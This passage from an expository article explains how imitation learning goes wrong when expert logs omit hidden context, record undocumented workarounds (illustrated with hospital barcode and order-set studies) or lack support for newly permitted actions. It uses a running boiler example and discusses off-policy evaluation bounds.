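The clone will probably pull lever 1 again. If it does and the signal is negative again, the probability rises to 0.92. When Swamy and colleagues ran simulations with these settings, the clone repeated its first lever indefinitely and was right in about one episode in five, the rate expected by chance. A learner that did not treat its own pulls as evidence matched the expert.

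Swamy and colleagues call this repetition latching. It resembles the copycat behaviour that Wen and colleagues measured, but here the clone's inference is exactly right for the expert's data, so more of the same log would not correct the latching. The outcome is also hard to predict, because a small change in the expert's or the signal's error rate can make a successful clone fail. A less reliable expert can even help, because their pulls are weaker evidence.

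The remedy is to let the learner act during training, either with an expert who answers queries, as in DAgger, or in a simulator. Swamy and colleagues bound the gap between the expert's average reward and the learner's over very long episodes. For DAgger-like methods, the gap is at most $\epsilon H$, where $\epsilon$ is the error the learner settles to on its own runs and $H$ is the reward lost in recovering from one mistake. For cloning, the bound is the sum of the errors at every step from the beginning, and on some tasks the gap is about that large. Mistakes the clone makes before it has had time to recognise the context can therefore lower its performance for the rest of the episode.

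A further test used simulated robots that had to run at a target speed, which the expert knew from the start. On HalfCheetah, the learner received only a signal showing whether it was above or below the target. Giving the clone the last five time steps lowered its average score, while the same history caused no sharp drop for DAgger and eventually made its actions more accurate. Results were similar on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the learner found out the target speed after 200 steps, though each average comes from only four runs.

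An imitator can infer unrecorded context from the history only if that context lasts and affects what the log records. If the boiler's vibration stopped within a minute and had no effect on the recorded pressure, the imitator would have nothing to infer it from.

### Removing noise with an instrument

Noise calls for a different method, which comes from economics. Suppose that the operator's rule is to cut the load by one unit for every unit of excess pressure, $s$. Part of the excess, $z$, was already present an hour ago, and the rest, $u$, comes from regulator drift since then. The drift also adds $u$ to the recorded load. The change in load that appears in the log is

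$$a = -s + u = -(z + u) + u = -z$$

If $z$ and $u$ are independent and have equal variance, an ordinary regression of $a$ on $s$ gives a slope of $-0.5$. Half of the variation in pressure comes from the drift, and the log contains no response to that half because the drift cancels the operator's correction. A clone would therefore react half as strongly as the operator meant to.

The solution is to use only the variation in pressure that comes from $z$:

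$$\frac{\text{Cov}(a, z)}{\text{Cov}(s, z)} = \frac{-\text{Var}(z)}{\text{Var}(z)} = -1$$

This recovers the operator's rule. A variable used like $z$ is called an instrumental variable, or instrument. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie et al., 2025) lists three conditions it must meet. It must be associated with the input, here the current pressure. It must have no direct effect on the action, so the operator must not also react to last hour's pressure. It must be independent of the noise, so the reading must come from before the drift.

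Shao extends this idea to experts who also had privileged information. Let $h_t$ be the history up to time $t$, and suppose that noise at one time is independent of noise $k$ steps earlier. The older history $h_{t-k}$ can then serve as the instrument, and the imitator's policy $\pi_h$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\,] = 0$$

The policy's actions must equal the expert's on average among cases that share the same older history. Shao's algorithm first trains a model to generate the last $k$ steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on these generated histories, which do not contain the noise that affected the real ones. The policy can still use the older history to infer what the expert knew.

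Under these assumptions, Shao proves that over $T$ steps the expert's total reward exceeds the imitator's by at most

$$T^2\,(c\,\epsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error in meeting the condition above, $\nu$ measures how weak the instrument is, $c$ depends on the noise distribution, and $\delta$ measures how much of the privileged information cannot be inferred from the history. Even a perfect fit, with $\epsilon = 0$, leaves $2\delta T^2$ in the bound.

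Shao tested the algorithm on a simulated version of the airline and on three simulated robots, using 40 expert runs of 500 steps each. In the airline task, ordinary cloning scored close to a random policy, and adding history did not help. A method that removed the noise but ignored the privileged information did better, and Shao's algorithm, which handles both, did best. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and at 20 steps it did about as well as the method that only removed noise, because readings that old contain little information about current demand.

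If $k$ is too large, the instrument is weak, and if it is too small, the instrument still contains the noise. Methods that use the immediately preceding state as the instrument performed considerably worse when Zeng and colleagues made the noise affect three consecutive actions instead of two. Their proposed test for choosing an earlier state is to estimate the policy with that state as the instrument, subtract the policy's predictions from the recorded actions, and check whether the remainder is independent of the state. The test works in linear systems if some of the noise is non-Gaussian, but if all of it is Gaussian, invalid instruments pass too. Shao considers it generally impossible to verify an instrument from a fixed log and relies on the user's knowledge of the system to choose $k$. For the boiler, the user would need to know how long the regulator's drift lasts.

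### A test in simulated mazes

Most of these experiments are small. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests the graph-based approach on two longer and harder tasks. In one, an ant-like robot with eight joints walks through a maze in a wind that none of its sensors measures. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass whose reading depends on both that direction and the wind. In the other, a humanoid robot with 21 joints walks through a maze during earth tremors. The expert knows the robot's velocity, while the imitator has a vibration sensor instead.

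The compass is a harmful input, like the braking of the car in the left lane. During the recording, its readings correlated with the expert's turns partly because of the wind. An imitator that learns to turn by the compass will turn into walls when the wind changes. The criterion of Zhang and colleagues excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities.

An episode can last 1,000 or 2,000 steps, which makes the full causal graph too large to analyse. Tagor and colleagues therefore find the right inputs for a short stretch of $k+1$ steps and reuse the answer throughout the episode. They prove this is correct if hidden influences reach back no more than $k$ steps and the causal structure is the same at every step. In the large ant maze, values of $k$ between 1 and 10 worked best.

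They compared four learning methods, each in an ordinary version that used all the inputs and a causal version that used only the selected ones. The table shows cloning, SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for the learner's own, while IQ-Learn infers a reward consistent with the expert's behaviour. Both use trial runs as well as demonstrations. The figures are percentages of runs that reached the goal after the wind or tremors changed.

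| Maze | Expert | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal SQIL | Causal cloning | Best ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 58.9 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 19.1 | 24.7 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The fourth method, GAIL, trains the imitator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's. Its causal version reached the goal in 74.1% of runs in the medium ant maze, but only 7.3% in the large one, and never in the humanoid mazes. The right inputs are therefore not enough without a learning method that can handle long tasks. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeded, and the differences there are too small to mean much.

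While the wind kept its original distribution, the ordinary versions of SQIL, IQ-Learn and GAIL did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better, because the compass was informative. The ordinary versions failed only when the wind changed. The causal versions also received several recent time steps, while the ordinary ones received only the current one, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, since the ordinary versions did well before the change. A trial under the old conditions would not have revealed the problem, unlike the brake-light failure, which appears as soon as the imitator takes control.

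Tagor and colleagues themselves added the hidden influences to existing maze tasks, so they knew the causal graph and could tell that the compass was the input to exclude. Engineers at a plant would have to work out the graph from their own knowledge, and a mistake could lead them to remove a useful sensor or keep a misleading one.

### When a hidden context becomes more or less common

Leaving out the compass solved the problem because the wind was never a good reason for the expert's turns. Vibration is a good reason to lower the load, so an imitator can't safely ignore it. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when such a context changes in frequency and is missing from the log but visible when the imitator is in use. The plant could easily face this situation if it installed a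 vibration sensor along with the new valve.

Each episode has one context $x$, which occurs with frequency $\rho_e(x)$ in the log and $\rho_o(x)$ in use. The learner can run policies in the real environment but receives no reward. The log shows only how often the expert took each action in each state, averaged over the contexts. Write $d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s,a)$ for the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the contexts have frequencies $\rho$, with later steps counting less. The ambiguity set of the expert's policy $\pi^*$ is

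$$\Upsilon_{\pi^*} = \{\, \pi' : d^{\pi'}_{\rho_o}(s,a) = d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}(s,a) \text{ for all } s, a \,\}$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over policies that involve no randomness. The set contains every such rule that would reproduce the log's totals if somebody ran it today.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the frequencies have not changed ($\rho_e = \rho_o$). Then, for any policy in the ambiguity set other than the expert's, there is a reward under which that policy is optimal and the expert's is not. Every policy in the set also has the same ambiguity set. So even when the frequencies stay the same, the log is not enough to rule out any of them.

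Suppose, for example, that a boiler has only two settings, and the operator chooses the low load on days with vibration and the high load on quiet days. If vibration occurs on 80% of recorded days, the log shows the low load on 80% of days and the high load on 20%. The reverse rule, high load with vibration and low load without, would produce an identical log if vibration occurred on 20% of days, because the log doesn't record vibration. A learner that chose the reverse rule when the operator's was right would set the wrong load every day.

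Knowing how often the boiler vibrated during the recording would show which rule the expert followed, unless it vibrated on exactly half the days, in which case both rules would produce each load equally often. If it vibrated on 80% of days, the reverse rule would have produced the low load on only 20% of days, but the log shows it on 80%. A learner that assumes the wrong frequency can infer the wrong rule. Suppose the boiler with the new valve vibrates on 20% of days, and the learner assumes that this was always so. The only fixed rule that would then give the low load on 80% of days is the reverse one. The imitator would match the log's proportions perfectly while running the boiler hard exactly when it vibrates. It would choose the wrong load every day, whereas an imitator that ignored the new sensor and picked loads at random in the log's proportions would be right on 32% of days.

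Theorem 2 generalises the example. It assumes that there are at least as many contexts as actions, that the context does not affect transitions between states, and that every context met in use also occurred in the log. Under these assumptions, there are two policies that can produce identical logs if the contexts occur with suitable frequencies. Each policy is optimal under one possible reward and the worst possible policy under another. The theorem does not show that every log is this ambiguous.

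A simulated recommender system came close to the worst case. The hidden context was 20 features of each user, and the learner had 100 expert runs. Imitation scored optimally when the distribution of users did not change. Its score fell as the distribution shifted, and when the new distribution mirrored the old one, the imitator learned a catastrophic policy even though it had succeeded by its own measure.

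The opposite case is a context that affects how states change but not the reward, such as the position of the walls in a maze. By Theorem 3, every policy in the ambiguity set is then optimal, provided again that every context met in use occurred in the log. In a test with a four-room maze, Tennenholtz and colleagues changed how often each arrangement of walls occurred, and the imitator did about as well as without the change.

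As stated, however, Theorem 3 seems too strong. Suppose a wall blocked the exit on half the recorded days, the expert stayed put on those days, and the exit is now always open. The walls are red on half of today's runs and blue on the other half, and both colours also occurred in the log on days with an open exit. A policy that leaves when the walls are red and stays put when they are blue matches the log's totals exactly, so it belongs to the ambiguity set, but the best policy now leaves every time. If the reward doesn't depend on the context, matching the totals guarantees the average reward that the expert earned during the recording. Once a constraint has lapsed, a higher average is often possible.

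Outside knowledge can help to choose between the two rules, and Tennenholtz and colleagues also analyse changes of limited size. Suppose the boiler now vibrates on 70% of days, odds of about 2.3 to 1. The operator's rule requires old odds of 4 to 1, and the reverse rule requires old odds of 1 to 4. An engineer who knows that the odds have changed by less than a factor of two can rule out the reverse rule. If the boiler now vibrates on half of all days, a limit on the change can't distinguish the rules, because both require the odds to have changed by a factor of four.

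### What a reward adds

A reward makes the problem solvable because it is evidence about the rules. In the boiler example, one vibrating day at low load would be enough to tell the two rules apart, since they imply opposite rewards for that day. With many states and contexts, trying everything is slow, so Tennenholtz and colleagues use the log to guide the search.

Their method looks for a policy with a high reward and subtracts a penalty for departing from the log's totals. A naive penalty would count against the right policy. On the new boiler, which vibrates on 20% of days, the operator's rule gives the low load on 20% of days, far from the log's 80%. So the method compares the policy with the log under whatever mix of contexts, $\rho_s$, brings the two closest together:

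$$\max_{\pi} \left[\, \text{reward}(\pi) - \lambda \min_{\rho_s} D\big(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o} \,\|\, d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_s}\big) \right]$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The log does not record the contexts, but each run took place in a single context, so the learner can reweight whole runs instead. It draws several random sets of weights, calculates $D$ for each, and keeps the set with the smallest $D$. It then improves the policy and repeats these steps. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this corrective trajectory sampling.

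In the boiler example, weights that reduce the low-load days to 20% of the log remove the penalty on the operator's rule. The reverse rule has no penalty either, because it fits the log with equal weights. The correction therefore only removes the log's bias toward the wrong rule, and choosing between the two rules depends on the reward.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method comes within $\epsilon$ of the best solution after a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, but they do not prove that the log speeds up learning. In their experiments, simulated robots fed, bathed and dressed patients or gave them a drink. The robots learned better policies with the log than from the reward alone, even without the correction. The hidden context included the patient's size, impairment and preferences. When the distribution of this context had shifted strongly,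 the correction could improve performance considerably.

### Testing for unrecorded knowledge

All these methods assume that somebody knows or suspects that the expert used unrecorded information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) proposes a statistical test for whether the expert did. Comparing the expert's accuracy with an algorithm's is not enough to show this, because an expert can use information the algorithm lacks and still make more mistakes overall.

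The test pairs cases with the same or nearly the same recorded features, such as two similar patients, one of whom the doctor admitted and the other sent home. If the doctor had only the recorded features, the choice was arbitrary, and swapping the two decisions should make them no less accurate on average. The test repeatedly swaps decisions at random across many pairs and counts how often the swapped decisions are at least as accurate as the real ones. If this almost never happens, the doctor's decisions contained information that the features lack. For example, if 100 pairs each contain one patient who turned out to need treatment and one who did not, arbitrary choices would pick the right patient in about 50 pairs, give or take 5. A doctor who picked the right patient in 70 would almost certainly have known something beyond the recorded features.

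Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors who decided whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors' decisions appeared to reflect information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. Alur and colleagues take this as a reason for doctors and algorithms to work together. The result also means that a clone given only the score's inputs could not reproduce everything the doctors knew.

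A negative result is weaker evidence, since close pairs may be scarce and the expert's knowledge may matter only in rare cases. The test also needs recorded outcomes, and it is easiest to interpret when the expert's decision does not change the outcome. The boiler operator's load settings would be a poor choice because a lower load makes an accident less likely. A better choice would be a forecast the operator writes down before each shift, such as whether the valve is likely to give trouble.

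## Workarounds that look like policy

Suppose the boiler's written procedure requires the bypass line to stay closed in normal operation, but the operator keeps opening it to spare the cracked valve. The log then contains many violations of the procedure that were made for a good reason but aren't marked as workarounds.

### What counts as a workaround

Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, defines a workaround as a change people make to an existing way of working to get past something they think is keeping them from a goal. The obstacle can be a fault, a missing resource, a rule or a manager's expectation, and the goal can be the organisation's or their own. Someone must also be able to think of a way round the obstacle and carry it out. The definition is broad, and anyone who cleans a log for training needs to know what it excludes.

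A workaround serves a goal, so mistakes don't count as workarounds, but one act can involve both. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes a workaround in which nurses who have several packets of tablets for one dose scan the same packet several times instead of scanning each one. If an unscanned packet holds a different drug that looks the same, giving it to the patient is an error.

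An authorised exception is a case that the rule was never meant to cover. Companies normally link each invoice to a purchase order, but a tax payment has none, as Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025) point out in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*. By contrast, purchasing software in an example cited by Alter could not issue an order for zero dollars, so staff worked around it by entering a cost of at least five dollars whenever a supplier offered something free. This would be a workaround even if a manager approved it. *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, a review of 84 papers by Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), counts approved cases as workarounds because the flaw in the system remains. An imitator should learn to process tax payments without a purchase order, but not to enter a false cost for free goods.

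Researchers disagree about whether violations for personal gain count as workarounds. Alter includes them, even fraud, and declines to draw a line. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk exclude them by requiring a workaround to have the same goal as the prescribed path. One of Alter's examples concerns stroke diagnoses in two New England states in the 1980s. After hospitals began to be paid by diagnosis instead of by service, the share of patients who received the more severe and better-paid diagnosis rose from 28% to 72%. If doctors chose the code for the money and not to describe the illness, this isn't a workaround under the narrower definition, though some of the rise may reflect more careful diagnosis. The narrower definition is better for sorting a log, since a workaround that meets it at least shows how to reach a legitimate goal. Under either definition, a system trained on these records could mistake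 a change in payment for a change in disease.

Finally, a workaround can become a lasting improvement. Hospital software offers order sets, which are prepared lists of the tests and drugs doctors often need in a given situation. At one 613-bed teaching hospital, the order set for heart failure left out aspirin, and doctors added it by hand 8% of the times they used the set. The committee in charge then added aspirin to the set, and ordering it became ordinary procedure. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* describes the same route from individual deviation to official practice.

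A workaround doesn't become policy just by lasting. Alter retells the story of a factory where engineers installed a temporary manual workaround because a new grinding machine had integration problems at first. The operators came to depend on the workaround and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never fully used the machine's capacity for efficient, precise work.

### Barcodes and order lists in hospitals

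Barcode medication systems are meant to prevent mix-ups. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packet, and the software compares both with the prescription. Koppel and colleagues studied their use at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, and analysed a month of software logs from four. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes, including chewed wristbands, dead batteries, and carts too big to fit into patients' rooms. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of 307,698 recorded drug administrations and for 4.2% of patient records.

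An override is an unusually well-documented workaround, because the software requires a reason. Even so, for 24,620 of the drug overrides, roughly three quarters, the recorded reason was only that the barcode would not scan, which doesn't show whether the packet, the scanner or something else was at fault.

Other workarounds left records that looked normal. Nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, carts and their own belts, and scanning a copy produced the same entry as scanning the wristband. In another example, a patient needs 4 mg of morphine but the pharmacy has sent a 10 mg syringe. The nurse gives 4 mg and leaves the record at 10 mg because correcting it takes extra steps. A system trained on such records would attribute the effects of 4 mg to a 10 mg dose.

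Counting workarounds of this kind requires an observer on the ward. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) used data from four Dutch hospitals, where observers followed 272 nurses between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew that someone was watching but not exactly what for. The observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations, or 62.7%. This isn't directly comparable with the 10.3% in the American logs, because the hospitals differed and an observer can see much more than overrides. Still, nurses on these wards followed the prescribed procedure in only a minority of the observed administrations.

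Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. With six or more patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high as with five or fewer. If nurses used workarounds in half of all administrations on a quiet ward, that ratio would imply about 85% on a busy one. The nurses' experience made no significant difference, which suggests that the workarounds had more to do with working conditions than with skill. Staffing is also a constraint that a medication log omits and that a hospital can lift by hiring.

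Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013) reviewed 58 studies in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* and found that nurses pass workarounds on informally, particularly from senior to junior staff. They also found that scanning a substitute wristband was more common on long-term wards, probably because nurses there knew their patients. Recognising a patient's face is a fair replacement for scanning their wristband, but the log does not record it, so an imitator that had learned to skip the check would have no other way to identify the patient.

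Software can also fill a log with actions that people didn't fully intend. Between January 2014 and July 2017, doctors at the teaching hospital with the aspirin problem placed 1.44 million medication orders from preset lists, called order sets, and cancelled 32,072 within 30 minutes. For 68 items, doctors were significantly more likely to cancel an order placed from a list than an order for the same drug entered separately. One was atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, on the neurology admission list. Doctors probably accepted what the list offered and then changed their minds.

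This is evidence that defaults affect particular orders, but not that lists cause mistakes in general. Another 143 items were significantly less likely to be cancelled when ordered from the list, and the overall cancellation rate was also lower for list orders (2.2%) than for separate orders (3.9%). A doctor may also cancel because the patient's condition has changed, and the data did not show which items the software had ticked in advance. Still, in a training set that kept the orders but dropped the cancellations, all 32,072 would appear as expert decisions.

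The same hospital's list for joint replacements shows the reverse problem. Doctors used it 17,250 times but ordered intravenous hydromorphone, a strong painkiller, from it only once. They ordered the drug separately 1,043 times within ten minutes of using the list. The list displayed the drug only after a doctor had ticked a box for severe pain, and ordering it separately was evidently easier. An imitator trained only on orders from the list would almost never order the drug for these patients. One trained on clicks, like an agent built from recordings of office work, would learn to order it separately. The choice of drug may have been medically sound even though doctors used a workaround to order it.

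### From obstacle to training label

When the valve in the boiler room cracks, the prescribed way of running the boiler becomes dangerous. The operator opens the bypass, finds that it helps, and does it again the next day. The log records "open" but not the reason. New operators pick up the habit from old ones. After a few years, "open" is the usual reading, and an engineer checking the log for anomalies would be more likely to question a closed bypass than an open one.

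A log that also covers a period before the crack does not necessarily help. Suppose it contains one year with a sound valve, when operators opened the bypass 2% of the time, and four years with the cracked one, when they opened it 95% of the time. If demand and pressure don't reveal which valve was in place, the imitator learns the average:

$$p(\text{open}) = \frac{1 \times 0.02 + 4 \times 0.95}{5} = 0.764$$

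After the repair, an imitator that reproduces the log's frequencies will open the bypass 76% of the time, although 2% would be enough. An imitator that always takes the most common action will open it every time, which the operators did not do even when the valve was cracked.

Retraining can entrench the error. If the plant adds a year of the second imitator's own operation to the log, the share of open readings rises to 80%. Giving recent data more weight would strengthen the error further, even though the new entries all come from a boiler with a sound valve.

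### Comparing logs with procedures

One way to look for workarounds is to compare what people did with what they were supposed to do. Process mining methods reconstruct how work is done from event logs, which list the steps of each case in order. One of these methods, conformance checking, compares each recorded sequence, or trace, with a model of the prescribed process.

For the boiler, the model might be "read pressure, confirm bypass closed, set load" and a trace might be "read pressure, open bypass, set load". A common technique finds the alignment between the two that needs the fewest changes. Here it needs two, because the trace omits the prescribed step "confirm bypass closed" and adds "open bypass".

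This would find the bypass, but only because the log records it. The copied wristband barcodes and the five-dollar orders produce traces that match the procedure exactly. Grohs and colleagues note that conformance checking treats all deviations equally, although many are false alarms and some are improvements.

Other detectors learn from traces already marked "normal" or "deviant". *Business Process Deviance Mining* (Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) reviews and tests these methods. The simplest counts how often each activity occurs in a trace and gives the counts to a standard classifier, such as a decision tree. For a boiler shift, the counts might be three bypass openings and two load reductions, and the tree might learn that any shift with a bypass opening is deviant. More elaborate methods look for repeated sequences or for activities that occur together. On six datasets from software,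 hospitals and an insurer, they did only slightly better than simple counts.

A method could achieve high accuracy on such a test without being able to recognise a workaround. In one of the hospital datasets, a case was "deviant" if a patient with chest pain spent more than 180 minutes in the emergency department. A classifier can learn to predict slow cases without distinguishing a nurse who skipped a step from a patient who was very ill. Grohs and colleagues mention semi-automatic and fully automatic detectors made specifically for workarounds, but give no accuracy figures for them.

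Measuring accuracy requires knowing which deviations were workarounds, and real logs rarely include that. Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen (2025) describe this problem in *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques*, where they used records from a manufacturing process at Omron, an industrial partner. A deviation could have come from timing problems in the recording, a worker doing two things at once, or two workers briefly swapping roles. Finding out which would have taken extensive manual inspection and help from the company's staff.

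They generate artificial logs in three stages. They model the expected process, add patterns of deviant behaviour, and then add patterns of faulty recording. Each deviation is tagged, so a detector's output can be scored against the truth. For the boiler, the first stage would keep the bypass closed, the second would have operators open it, and the third might make the position sensor stick. Such a log can show whether a detector confuses a stuck sensor with an open bypass, but not how it would perform on workarounds that nobody thought to simulate. The hospital observers found many workarounds that nobody would have guessed.

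On the Dutch wards, where 62.7% of administrations involved a workaround, a detector that looks for rare behaviour might well flag the nurses who followed the procedure.

### Judging a deviation

Once an analyst has found a deviation, someone has to decide whether it was bad. Grohs and colleagues offer a procedure for this based on 32 earlier papers, interviews with six practitioners and a discussion with three researchers. It has five steps, which use eleven factors to sort deviations into seven categories. The analyst stops at the first step that gives a verdict.

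| Step | What the analyst checks | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the log is accurate | False alarm (log) |
| 2 | Whether the prescribed process is correct and suits these records | False alarm (model) |
| 3 | Whether the case was of a special type or conditions were beyond the organisation's control | Exception |
| 4 | The effect on compliance, outcome, performance and standardisation | Neutral |
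| 5 | Whether a response would work and what it would cost | Positive, negative, or not worth a response |

While the valve is cracked, opening the bypass passes the first two steps, because the sensor works and the procedure is right for a sound valve. The action probably stops at the third step as an exception, at least until the plant has had time to replace the valve. After the repair, the same action would reach the fourth step and probably be labelled negative because it wastes steam. The second step can also reveal a mismatch of dates. If the plant rewrites its procedure for the new valve and compares the old log with it, every cautious load of 60 may look like a deviation because the procedure is newer than the records.

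The framework's advice is to filter out exceptions. This makes sense for helping managers decide what to act on, because a justified exception needs no action. For training data, it is nearly the opposite of what is needed. An exception that the analyst has taken off the list of problems is still in the log, and an imitator will keep copying it after the conditions that justified it are gone.

Grohs and colleagues tested the framework on eight practitioners with an average of 14.6 years' experience in process analysis, each of whom assessed four invented deviations. None found a factor missing, and most reached similar assessments. But the researchers did not score the assessments as right or wrong, because the examples left too much to interpretation. The test therefore supports using the framework as a checklist but does not measure its accuracy.

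### The case for keeping workarounds

Deleting every deviation from the log before training assumes that the prescribed procedure is right, but sometimes the procedure needs correcting. *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014) describes a split in the research: work on compliance treats workarounds as failures of control, while work on redesigning processes treats them as an important source of improvement.

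Alter cites engineers whose software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids. They had learned from experience to get correct answers by entering the temperature coefficients as if the pipes were meant to run cold. A data-quality filter might remove these inputs because they were false under the procedure. But the resulting designs were correct, and the engineers knew something about the software that its makers had missed. If the makers later fixed the fault, though, an imitator that kept entering the false values would produce wrong designs.

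Deletion also skews the remaining data. Removing every administration with a workaround from the Dutch data would leave 2,160 of 5,793, with too few from evening rounds and from wards with many patients per nurse. An imitator trained on the rest would learn mostly from calm conditions and have few examples of what to do when a wristband is missing and six people are waiting. Deleting every boiler entry with an open bypass would likewise remove most of the operator's responses to the vibration.

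There is little evidence, however, that workarounds do good. Debono and colleagues found no study that had measured a benefit to patient safety, though several suggested one. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014) likewise finds that few studies report better performance. In an earlier analysis of the same four hospitals, van der Veen and colleagues found that workarounds were associated with medication errors, though workload might partly explain this by causing both. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk conjecture that workarounds may have prevented more medical errors than they caused, since many compensate for bad technology. Few of the nursing studies measured outcomes, so the lack of proven benefits is only weak evidence against workarounds.

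What matters for training is how the workaround compares with the procedure, both with the obstacle and without it. Write $c$ for the condition and $r$ for the reward, and define the advantage of the workaround as

$$\Delta(c) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid do(\text{workaround}),\, c\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid do(\text{procedure}),\, c\,]$$

Suppose that opening the bypass wastes 2 units of steam a day and, while the valve is cracked, avoids expected accident losses of 10. Then $\Delta(\text{cracked}) = 8$ and $\Delta(\text{sound}) = -2$, so the imitator should stop opening the bypass after the repair. Now suppose the open line also keeps a pipe further along from freezing, which is worth 5 units a day. Then $\Delta(\text{sound}) = 3$, so the procedure was wrong even before the valve cracked, and deleting the deviations from the logs would remove the only evidence of that.

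These two cases look the same in the boiler log. If the operators always opened the bypass while the valve was cracked, the log also doesn't show what would have happened if they had closed the bypass during that time. Records from similar sites with and without the obstacle would help, but only if people at each site sometimes followed the procedure and sometimes didn't. Even then, they may have used the workaround on harder days, which would make it look worse than it is.

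If anyone knows when the obstacle went away, what people did afterwards is another useful sign. Operators who close the bypass as soon as the new valve is in were probably responding to the crack. If they keep opening it, they may know about the frozen pipe, or they may be used to the workaround, like the operators of the grinding machine. Asking them takes little effort, and they may mention the pipe. If they can't say why they do it, the plant can close the bypass on randomly chosen days, leave it open on the others, and measure the steam and the temperature of the pipe.

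## Actions the old constraint ruled out

The boiler log has no results for loads above 60, and the main benefit of the new valve is being able to run at those loads. The support of a log is the set of situation-action pairs that occur in it with non-zero probability. A constraint removes actions from the support, and they remain missing from the old entries after the constraint ends.

### Estimating one policy from another policy's log

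Off-policy evaluation means using a log made under one policy, the logging policy, to estimate how well a different policy would do. Let $\mu(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the logging policy chose action $a$ in the recorded situation $x$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ the probability that the new policy would choose it. The inverse-propensity estimate of the new policy's value is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

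The ratio corrects for how often each action appears in the log. Suppose at a steam demand of 50, the operators chose a load of 50 on 80% of days and 40 on the rest. To evaluate a policy that always chooses 40, the formula multiplies the result of each day at 40 by $1/0.2 = 5$ and all other results by zero. The few days at 40 then represent the whole period. The estimate is right on average if $\mu$ is positive wherever $\pi$ is, and if no hidden context influenced both the choice and the result.

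For a load of 100, $\mu$ is zero. No entry contains that load, so the formula never divides by zero and returns an ordinary-looking number. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that this number leaves out exactly the reward that the new policy would earn from unsupported actions. In effect, the formula gives each of those actions a reward of zero.

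The log may also lack actions the constraint permitted. An operator who always chose 60 when demand was 100 left no record of what would have happened at 50. A consistent expert is close to a deterministic logging policy, and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods cannot evaluate untried actions when the logging policy is deterministic.

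### What the log still implies

The log can still be used to set upper and lower bounds on the new policy's value. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into a part that can be estimated from the log and a part that cannot, and fill in the second part with the best possible outcomes and then the worst. With no further assumptions, this gives a version of Manski bounds.

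Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and a new policy would use a formerly forbidden action in 30% of cases. In the other 70% it does what the old policy did, with an average outcome of 0.8. In the 30%, the old action averaged 0.5. Then

$$V_{\text{old}} = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0 \;\le\; V_{\text{new}} \;\le\; 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 1$$

so the new policy is worth anywhere from 0.56 to 0.86. It beats the old one if the forbidden action averages more than 0.5 in those cases, and the log has no data on whether it does. A log ten times as long would give a more precise figure for the 0.56, but the interval would still be 0.30 wide.

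The inverse-propensity formula gives 0.56 here, the bottom of the interval. If we subtract 1 from every outcome, so that outcomes run from −1 to 0, the formula gives $0.7 \times (-0.2) = -0.14$, which is 0.86 on the original scale. This shift should make no difference, but it moves the estimate from one end of the interval to the other because the formula counts unsupported actions as zero, which is now the best outcome instead of the worst. In experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, the same shift badly damaged policies trained with the formula. They also prove that, however much data there is, such training can pick a policy that falls short of the best one by up to the range of rewards times the largest share of unsupported actions in any candidate policy.

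An easy way to check for the problem is to average the ratios $\pi/\mu$. The average is 1 when the log has full support for the new policy. In the example it is 0.7, and the missing 0.3 is the share of decisions for which the log has no evidence. Sachdeva and colleagues call this share the support divergence.

### Narrowing the bounds

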